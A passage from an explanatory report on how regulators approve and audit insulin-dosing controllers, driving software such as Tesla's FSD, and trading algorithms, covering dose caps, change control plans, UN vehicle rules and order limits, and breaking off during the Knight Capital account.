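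Some controllers also adjust themselves while in use. Each time the user changes the disposable pump, Omnipod 5 re-estimates their daily insulin needs from their recent insulin use. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, starts with only the patient's weight and then adapts. The FAA treats this kind of adjustment as a research topic when the system is a neural network. The FDA could accept these controllers partly because people wrote the adjustment rules, so a reviewer can check how far and how fast the dose can drift.

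Control-IQ limits the insulin doses it calculates. In the decision memorandum reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN190034 · Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc* (2019), the FDA describes software that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and steers it towards 112.5–160 mg/dL, or 140–160 during exercise. According to Tandem's user guide, the software stops basal insulin if it predicts a value below 70. If it predicts a value above 180, it can give an extra dose at most once an hour. That dose is 60% of what the standard formula recommends, up to a maximum of 6 units. Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate after 20 minutes without sensor readings, according to Innolitics. In February 2026 the FDA also cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software, which is designed to pause insulin before glucose falls too low, as a controller in its own right (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

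Such limits are a simple kind of shield, but they limit the dose much better than the harm, because the same dose affects people differently. By a common rule of thumb, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 1,800 mg/dL divided by the number of units the person needs each day. Six units would therefore lower glucose by about 120 mg/dL in someone who needs 90 units a day, but by about 600 mg/dL in someone who needs 18, which is far more than they could survive without treatment. The standard formula would not normally recommend 6 units for the second person, but it could if they had entered the wrong settings, and the cap would allow that dose. This is partly why Tandem requires users to weigh at least 55 pounds and need at least 10 units a day.

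The documents reviewed here identify no cleared controller that doses by a learned policy, but outsiders cannot rule one out because the special controls do not require makers to publish their algorithms. The makers of the controllers described here present them as feedback formulas, predictive models and written adjustment rules, not as neural networks, though engineers probably tuned many of the numbers on patient data. The FDA's Control-IQ memorandum gives the inputs, prediction time and targets without naming the type of algorithm. The FDA (2025) cleared an updated Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025, and the web page that reproduces the clearance letter has "N/A" under "AI/ML Overview", but that entry comes from the website, not the agency. Researchers have tried a neural-network controller on patients, in a trial that a later section covers.

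### What a trial can and cannot show

A reviewer can learn how a dosing algorithm performed in a trial without knowing anything about its logic. In Tandem's main trial of Control-IQ, 112 people used the software for six months, while 56 used a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.6% to 1.6% with Control-IQ and from 2.8% to 2.3% without it.

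Nobody in either group had a severe low in blood sugar. But 112 people for half a year is only 56 years of use, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3/56, or about one severe low for every 19 years of use. The FDA's reviewers noted that the trial was too small to compare rates of severe lows or ketoacidosis, and that its participants were better educated than typical users. They therefore decided to order a follow-up study of at least 1,354 people for a year. A study of that size is practical because it compares against existing treatment, under which these events are fairly common.

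Outcomes can also be ambiguous. Control-IQ users reported 13 episodes of high glucose or ketosis (a build-up of the acids that can lead to ketoacidosis), against 2 in the comparison group. The Control-IQ group was twice as large, but that would explain only part of the difference. Home blood ketone meters recorded similar numbers of high readings, 14 in the Control-IQ group and 15 in the other. The FDA thought that the two groups might have reported episodes differently.

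The trial also uncovered two unanticipated software faults. One made the controller stop basal insulin and give extra doses when it should not have. The other wrongly stopped insulin for about 45 people after an incomplete dose request, and one of them developed ketosis. Tandem paused the trial each time and patched the software. Its hazard analysis traced every identified risk to a control but, as with MCAS, could not cover risks that nobody had identified. Because of the patches, the six-month results come from more than one version of the software.

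### Changing a learned controller without a new submission

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA (2025) took 68 days to clear Control-IQ+, Tandem's update to Control-IQ, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that a further clearance took 73 days. The Omnipod 5 update took almost six months. At that pace, a company that wanted to retrain a network every quarter could spend most of its time waiting for clearance.

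In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that a plan must cover the planned changes, the method for making them, and their impact.

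1. The maker describes the specific changes it wants to be able to make, such as retraining the weights on new data.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting the data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, and fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device itself.
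5. If a later change is in the plan and passes every test, the maker records the evidence and releases the update without a new submission.

No plan can cover a change of intended use. If an update fails a test, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker has to go back to the FDA to depart from the protocol or make a significant change that the plan does not describe.

Suppose a company has clearance for a learned insulin controller. A neural network with fixed weights uses the last three hours of glucose and insulin data to set the dose for the next five minutes, and hand-written code caps that dose. After a year, the company finds that many users have high blood glucose after dinner. Its plan for updates allows it to retrain the network on data from adult users, but not to raise the cap, add a heart-rate sensor or offer the device to children.

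The protocol requires the company to keep a fifth of its users' data out of training, build simulated patients from those data, and run the new network on them. Time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) must not fall by more than one percentage point, and time below 54 mg/dL must not rise in any listed group of users. The retrained network raises time in range from 71% to 73%. Time below 54 stays at 0.3% overall, but among people who need less than 20 units a day it rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, or about three more minutes a day. The company therefore cannot release this version, although most users would be better off with it. It can retrain with more data from the affected group, but it should then test on new users, because if it keeps testing new versions on the same users, a version will eventually pass by luck.

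Comparing every release with the version that the FDA originally cleared prevents small losses from adding up across releases. If the company compares each release only with the previous one, ten releases in a row could each lose one percentage point and pass, and together they would lose as much as Control-IQ's users gained in the trial.

Change control plans work better for software that reads X-rays than for software that gives doses. A maker can run a new X-ray model on stored images and compare its answers with the known diagnoses. Stored glucose data show only what happened after the doses that the old controller gave. To learn what would have happened after different doses, the maker needs a simulator or a new trial, and a new trial removes much of the plan's advantage. The FDA has accepted simulated patients in place of animal tests of insulin controllers since 2008, and its closed-loop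 guidance covers how makers should show that a simulator is credible. But the evidence for the controller then depends on the simulator being accurate, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out about software in general.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the rest of the life cycle of AI-enabled devices. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, noted that the agency encouraged manufacturers to use change control plans and closely linked transparency to unbiased results.

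### The European route

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems that decide a patient's treatment in class III, the highest class, so a controller in class II in America can be in class III in Europe. The maker applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the maker's quality management system, technical documentation and clinical evidence, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The maker also needs the notified body's approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance.

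The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties for learned controllers. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Its maker must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The Act also has its own version of a change control plan. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the maker specified in advance and that the original assessment covered.

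The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so the difference between a written and a learned policy matters legally in Europe. A neural network falls under the Act, but a PID controller probably does not. Model-predictive control is harder to classify. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among the AI technologies for notified bodies. A model-predictive controller searches for the best dose, but that does not settle whether it counts as AI.

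The Omnibus also delays the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it delays them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where makers can skip an AI Act duty because product law already gives equal protection.

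A maker that puts a controller on sale before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares existing products a sudden burden, but if regulators treat retraining as a significant change, it also gives makers a reason not to retrain an old network even when doing so would make it safer.

Aviation and road vehicles are on a different list in the Act, so most of its duties do not apply to them directly. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for those sectors. The Omnibus extends this obligation to more parts of the EU's aviation law. The AI Act will therefore affect aircraft makers mainly through EASA's rules, which is why EASA presented its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act. Lawmakers moved machinery to the same list in 2026 but did not move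 medical devices, so makers of insulin controllers still have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law.

### The four audit questions in medicine

An auditor can trace a controller's safety measures to hazards, whether people wrote the policy or a computer learned it. For a PID formula, the auditor can also trace each dose to a requirement if the maker discloses the formula, but a controller can meet the special controls and do well in a trial without this tracing. For a neural network, the auditor would have the hazard analysis, the training data and the trial results, but no explanation of why the network outputs 0.3 units rather than 0.2.

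Caps on dosing apply in every situation, if the code that enforces them works, but they only partly limit what the algorithm can do in untested ones. The trial provides evidence about people like its participants, who were aged 14 to 71, but little about a combination of illness, exercise and a failing sensor that none of them experienced. Trials of written controllers have the same gap, but an engineer can work through a written formula to find what the controller would do in an untested case.

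The FDA's minimum record covers commands, alarms, malfunctions and connections, but not the glucose readings or calculations needed to reconstruct a dose. Tandem's Control-IQ also logs every calculation at five-minute intervals, along with the user's settings and key presses. With that much data and the right software version, an investigator could replay a neural network as exactly as a formula. The replay might still not explain why a patient was harmed, because the cause may be a run or a missed meal that the patient never entered.

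Outcome evidence is weakest when an algorithm changes after approval. A trial supports the version its patients used, and that version is no longer in use after retraining, which can alter every dose. Under a change control plan, the maker replaces the lost evidence with its own tests, following a protocol the FDA has approved. The FDA does not review the results before patients receive the update.

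## How do vehicle regulators approve software that learned to drive?

European authorities approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government investigates if something goes wrong. Neither system has a decisive test for a learned driving policy. Serious crashes are too rare for a trial like those for insulin controllers, and nobody has specified careful driving in enough detail to trace it to code. Regulators therefore examine the manufacturer's organisation and its safety arguments before launch, and monitor the cars afterwards.

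### Three standards, none of them law

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers harm from faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a bug. Engineers score each dangerous malfunction for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone (up to 4), and for how hard the harm would be to avoid (up to 3). They then use a table to find the automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, but adding the scores gives the same answer: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

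A fault that made a car swerve on a motorway could kill someone (3), cars spend much of their time on motorways (4), and few drivers could recover in time (3), so the steering software belongs at level D. At that level ISO 26262 strongly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which is as uninformative about a neural network in a car as it is in an aircraft. If the engineers instead assume that at least 99% of drivers could correct the swerve, the third score falls to 1 and the level to B. The assumption about drivers therefore affects how much evidence the manufacturer needs, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions did for MCAS.

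ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken. For example, low sun throws the shadow of a bridge across a motorway, a learned policy treats the shadow as an obstacle, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry, even though the camera, computer and code all worked as designed. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for such triggering conditions and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown, and safe or hazardous. They deal with known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), and look for unknown ones through extensive driving and simulation. Because nobody can list the hazards that are still unknown, the engineers eventually have to argue from how far the car has driven without meeting a new one, and the rule of three limits how strong that argument can be.

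ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard because it needs less consensus. Engineers who follow it write safety requirements for the learned component, specify and check its data, build an argument that the component meets its requirements, and monitor it after release. In the shadow example, they would have to show how many training images contained hard shadows and how they had checked the labels. The process is similar to EASA's learning assurance.

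None of the three standards is law. Manufacturers follow them because customers' contracts require it and because courts may treat them as the state of the art. UN regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, and some refer to the standards. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 has less official weight so far. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, a UN working group on AI lists it among the sources that manufacturers could use to manage risks.

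### The first global rules for driverless cars

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two versions of its rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed for). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States. Each country in the 1998 agreement decides how much of the regulation to write into its own law.

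The two texts share their main requirements, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft, describe. Applied to the car that brakes for shadows, they work like this:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, which covers the product from development to the end of its use. Auditors would check that a customer's complaint about sudden braking reaches someone who can assess it and order a fix.
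- It tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and shows that each test environment is credible. If the simulator draws shadows that look nothing like those a real camera records, a million simulated bridges prove little.
- It writes a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence for each step. The argument would have to cover false braking as well as missed obstacles.
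- After launch, it monitors the fleet, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities.
- The car stores safety-related data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format.

The manufacturer also has to describe the ODD, including roads, speeds, weather and lighting. Sidley quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but found no quantitative performance threshold in the draft. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

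The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of proposed guidance, this is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they define and apply it. That flexibility is reasonable because careful driving differs between Naples and Oslo, but it means that manufacturers help set the standard their own software must meet.

Regulators could notice a deteriorating policy sooner if monitoring counted near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common. The European Commission tested several warning measures on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these results come from human drivers, and a learned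 policy may fail in ways that a short following distance does not predict.

The rules do not treat learned driving software as a separate class, as far as the official summaries show. An earlier draft mentioned AI, and CLEPA and OICA, trade associations for suppliers and car makers, submitted a paper about clarifying that statement, *ADS* (2025). The forum has left special treatment for a second phase of work, which includes "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which its mandate requires to be technology-neutral.

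In October 2026, Japan argued for regulatory action on end-to-end driving systems. Its paper says they respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. But it also says that their decisions are hard to see into, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. These problems correspond closely to the audit questions about bounding behaviour and explaining past actions. Japan proposed only a process for deciding whether to write specific requirements. Some developers, including Waymo and NVIDIA, add separate layers that check or back up the learned driver.

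### Auditing the company instead of the network

The UN's working group on AI is preparing a reference document, not a regulation. Its April 2026 draft defines AI-based systems as "connectionist" systems trained by machine learning, which in practice means neural networks. This definition excludes hand-written planners, but it would also exclude a decision tree fitted to driving data, which is a learned policy. The group's catalogue that month listed 23 risks, including poisoned training data and "concept drift", in which the world changes until the training data no longer match it. The UK proposed adding organisational risks, such as too little independence between the people who build a model and those who check it.

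On 22 October 2026 the Netherlands suggested a way to regulate learned driving software. Manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, and authorities would audit that system. Manufacturers would run it alongside their existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to the Dutch presentation, the advantages include that regulators would not need AI test procedures for individual products or a new approval for each model update.

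There is a good argument for the proposal. A company can end up training its network to pass a fixed test, and the network may still fail on roads the test didn't cover. If an auditor finds that the company never checks its labels, or lets the same team build and approve a model, that problem affects every future version.

The weakness of the Dutch proposal is that a well-run company can still release a bad network. The FDA's change control plans guard against this with pass marks fixed in advance. If auditors only confirmed that a car maker had a testing process, the maker could choose its own tests and pass marks. The proposal would be much stronger if authorities also approved the tests and pass marks, though this would bring back some of the product-specific work it aims to avoid.

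### How Tesla's system won approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised on 10 April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems (The Next Web, 2026). This is the best-known European approval of a learned driving policy, and it did not use the new UN rules. FSD Supervised steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads, and recent versions rely on neural networks trained on recorded driving. It is legally driver assistance because a human must watch the road and remains responsible.

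The system did not fully comply with Regulation 171, so RDW also used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026). Article 39 lets a country provisionally approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate, if it is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it, and the European Commission could extend it to the whole EU after a vote by member states. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free motorway driving.

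Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. If a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car gives warnings and eventually disables the system for a time. RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of this monitoring. By June, it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe" as the others. Neither claim compares the system with an attentive person driving an ordinary modern car.

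RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes the evidence. RDW examined the system for over 18 months and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, and compared test vehicles equipped with the system to recent Teslas without it.

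Most of those 1.8 million kilometres cannot have come from the 3,000 hours of testing, which would cover about 150,000 kilometres at 50 km/h. The rest must be data that Tesla's vehicles collected. RDW says it checked how Tesla gathered the data and that its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. These checks are a real safeguard, but they are not the same as collecting the data independently. Even if no serious event occurred in the whole 1.8 million kilometres, the rule of three would only put the rate below one per 600,000 kilometres.

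In June, Reuters found that Tesla had also given RDW the company's own published safety statistics, which independent researchers consider misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Two days later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister denied that Tesla had misled the regulator. RDW's account of its own tests supports the denial, but outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the assessment is confidential.

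Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that RDW's approval process has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024, and that it covered more than 400 requirements. The public knows that number and the total hours and distance, but not the test results or the safety analysis. RDW justifies the confidentiality by saying that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. RDW has seen the evidence, so it may be able to audit the policy, but outsiders have almost no way to check its judgement.

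### What 24 million kilometres can show

RDW also monitors the system in use, and now requires monthly reports instead of yearly ones. In June it announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents".

By the rule of three, the true rate of relevant incidents could still be as high as 3 in 24 million, or one per 8 million kilometres. The announcement doesn't define "relevant", so it is unclear whether that rate is good. The baseline for deaths on Dutch roads is roughly five per billion vehicle-kilometres. At that rate, ordinary traffic would produce about 0.12 deaths over the same distance, so a record of none is expected. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the ordinary one, the cars would need to cover 600 million kilometres without a death. At the pace of those first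 ten weeks, that would take about four and a half years, during which Tesla would probably change the software many times.

RDW also doesn't make clear whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. The total may count only assisted driving, since it averages only 600 kilometres per car. If it includes manual driving, the evidence is even weaker.

Driver supervision limits the inference more than any of this, because the record describes the software and the human together. Suppose that the policy makes a dangerous mistake e times per kilometre and that drivers fail to catch a share m of them. Incidents then occur at a rate of e × m, and the Dutch record bounds only that product:

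e × m ≤ 1 / 8,000,000

If drivers miss one dangerous mistake in a thousand, the software's rate of such mistakes, e, could be as high as one per 8,000 kilometres. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 kilometres a year would make more than one dangerous mistake annually, and the fleet's record could still be clean. That rate would be tolerable for driver assistance but disastrous for a car without a driver. Counting how often drivers took over, and why, would help to separate e from m, the share of mistakes that drivers miss, but RDW's explanation doesn't include those figures.

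The value of m is also unlikely to stay constant. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. The videos are mostly evidence that some American drivers do this, and don't measure how many. One owner who sleeps while the system drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." If better software makes drivers less attentive, m rises as e falls, and the combined system may improve less than the software does.

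In late November RDW said it had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is encouraging, but it does not show that the fleet had no incidents.

### The critics and the European vote

The most persistent critic is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group. Its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), argues that there is no convincing research evidence that assisted driving adds safety beyond the automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that European cars must already have. The letter also objects to the procedure, because if the Commission authorises an Article 39 exemption, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the general rules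 to match, so a closed committee's vote on one product also decides what every manufacturer may do.

The letter also cites American evidence. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether FSD fails to detect when glare or something else impairs its cameras, or fails to warn drivers when this happens. It is separately investigating whether FSD runs red lights. RDW replies that the European and American software versions are not comparable. That may well be true, but then Tesla cannot use its much larger American mileage as evidence for the European version either.

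Much of the public argument concerned a setting that let drivers have the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval over speeding (Claims Journal, 2026, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*), and ETSC called the function illegal in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). In October, while Tesla was offering to rename the system, Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). On 3 November RDW approved a cap of 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), and the product became Tesla Assisted Driving.

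The speed setting indicated little about the system's overall safety, but it was a written rule that people could read, compare with the law and demand to change. Nobody outside Tesla and RDW could argue in the same way about how the network predicts what a cyclist will do. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system also now requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h and warns inattentive drivers sooner. These are hand-written limits on a learned policy, though they are far simpler than the formal following-distance rules that some engineers propose.

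As of early December 2026, the member states had not voted. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee's meeting had moved from 1 to 15 December, and that approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi counts twelve countries that have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, and cites a Commission letter saying that all parties still think technical changes are needed. If the proposal fails, the national approvals expire after six months.

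Recognition spread faster than independent checking. Popa found that the first five countries to follow the Netherlands had done no testing of their own, whereas Traficom (2026), the Finnish authority, said it was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions. The twelve recognitions therefore represent far fewer than twelve separate findings that the system is safe.

### The American alternative

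Tesla needed no such approval in the United States, where manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. These standards specify objective tests for parts such as brakes and lights. Sidley notes that no federal regulation covers automated driving systems, and thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the new UN text into its own rules. NHTSA has begun updating its guidance on these systems and plans chapters on safety cases and monitoring. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

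NHTSA mostly acts once cars are on the road, by investigating suspected defects and, if necessary, forcing a recall. People may be hurt before anyone examines the policy, but investigators can use evidence from millions of drivers, some of it public. ETSC's strongest specific complaints about the system come from American investigations because the Dutch file is not public.

American openness also has limits. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas carrying people, with driver assistance engaged, were stationary in live traffic lanes when fatal crashes occurred, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. ETSC argues that Europe should investigate such crashes as it does aviation accidents and publish the findings, because a fault in one car's software is present in every car that runs it. This would be useful whichever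 way the EU votes.

### The four audit questions in driving

An auditor of learned driving software can usually trace the requirement to avoid collisions only as far as the safety case, which links it to particular hazards, tests and training data but not to the weights that make a car brake. With a hand-written planner, the auditor can also trace it to the rules that make the car brake, although those rules may still omit much of what careful drivers do. UN Regulation 185 also has gaps. The UK pointed out in September 2026 that some of its requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement.

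For untested situations, the regulators rely on the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed to operate in), broad testing and, in Tesla's case, the driver. A speed cap holds on every road if the car identifies the limit correctly, but it doesn't ensure that the car will detect a child. Formal rules could constrain more of a planner's behaviour, but only if perception is accurate, and in most modern cars perception already depends on a learned component.

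Regulation 185 requires recorded data, which should let investigators establish what a driverless car did. To replay a network's decision, they would also need the camera images it received, and Japan's concern about reproducibility suggests that regulators cannot yet count on having them. With supervised systems, investigators also need to know where the driver was looking. In either case, the public may never see the investigators' findings.

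Change control worked well for the speed cap. RDW assessed the change, found no negative effect on how the system drives, left the original approval in place and notified nine other countries, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report. But lowering a written limit is about the easiest change to assess. RDW's explanations of the approval do not cover how much of the 18-month assessment it would repeat if Tesla retrained the network. Under the Dutch proposal for AI management systems, such an update would not need a new approval from authorities.

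## Why do financial regulators limit trading algorithms instead of certifying them?

Financial regulators supervise trading firms but don't approve their individual algorithms, which is much of what the Netherlands proposes for cars. A firm usually needs a licence, but can then write or train a new algorithm and start using it without outside permission. In return, the firm must test the algorithm, cap the orders it can send, monitor its trading, and keep records for regulators to inspect later.

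Regulators probably limit trading algorithms mainly because trading losses are easier to cap than injuries. A cap on what a firm can buy comes close to limiting the harm itself, unlike a cap on insulin doses. A firm that holds at most €50 million of shares loses €5 million if they all fall by 10%, whether a person wrote the algorithm or a computer learned it. Approval would also soon be out of date, because firms change their algorithms often and rivals adapt to them. An algorithm that behaved well in a regulator's test might behave differently a month later.

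### What European firms have to do

The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Before a firm deploys an algorithm that leads to orders, RTS 6 requires the firm to test it away from the live market. The tests must show that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the launch. The firm sets limits in advance on the number of securities traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of exchanges used. RTS 6 sets no pass marks for behaviour, so the firm largely decides what counts as a good enough test.

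While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. A separate surveillance system checks for possible market manipulation and must produce alerts by the next trading day.

The firm assesses its own algorithms and controls once a year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This test shows whether the computers can handle the load, but provides little evidence about whether the algorithm makes sensible decisions.

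### One order, seven checks

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares that last traded at €20. The broker's algorithm splits this "parent" order into "child" orders of 5,000 shares. It has bought 60,000 shares, an order for another 5,000 is unfilled, and it is about to order 5,000 more at €20.10. The limits below are invented, because regulators leave the numbers to the firm.

| Check | Limit | With this order |
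|---|---|---|
| Price collar | €19.60 to €20.40 | €20.10 |
| Order value | €250,000 | €100,500 |
| Order volume | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares |
| Messages to the exchange | 100 a second | 41 this second |
| Repeated executions | 50, then a person must restart the strategy | 14 |
| Total for the parent order | 100,000 shares | 70,000 shares |
| Firm's total exposure | €50 million | €43.3 million |

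The order passes. If the algorithm had misplaced a decimal point and bid €201, the price collar and the value limit would both have blocked it. An order with an extra zero in the quantity would have exceeded the value and volume limits.

A loop is harder to catch. If the algorithm miscounts its purchases and keeps buying after the parent order is full, every surplus order still has a normal price, value and volume. The check on the parent order's total blocks the first surplus order. Without that check, the limit on repeated executions would stop the strategy only after 30 surplus orders, worth about €3 million. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore tells firms to check the running total as well as each child order.

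These checks form a shield that blocks bad orders regardless of why the algorithm proposed them. They only work if people can't override them. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only warn. Its briefing draws on a review that followed a flash crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. UK regulators found in 2024 that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion and passed the other $189 billion to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it.

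### The American rules

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers use their connection. Such a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. It must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule contains much less detail than RTS 6 on how to test an algorithm.

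The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, issued guidance in March 2015 on supervising algorithmic strategies, including how to develop and test the software (*Regulatory Notice 15-09*). Under a rule the SEC approved in 2016, people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register with FINRA, but the algorithms themselves do not need a regulator's approval. FINRA acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Trading* page that even a reasonable set of controls may not prevent every failure.

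### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The software involved was entirely hand-written. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

Knight's order router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when the parent order was full and so would not stop.

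In July 2012 Knight's programmers prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. They reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, intending to delete the old code and have the flag activate the new function instead. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

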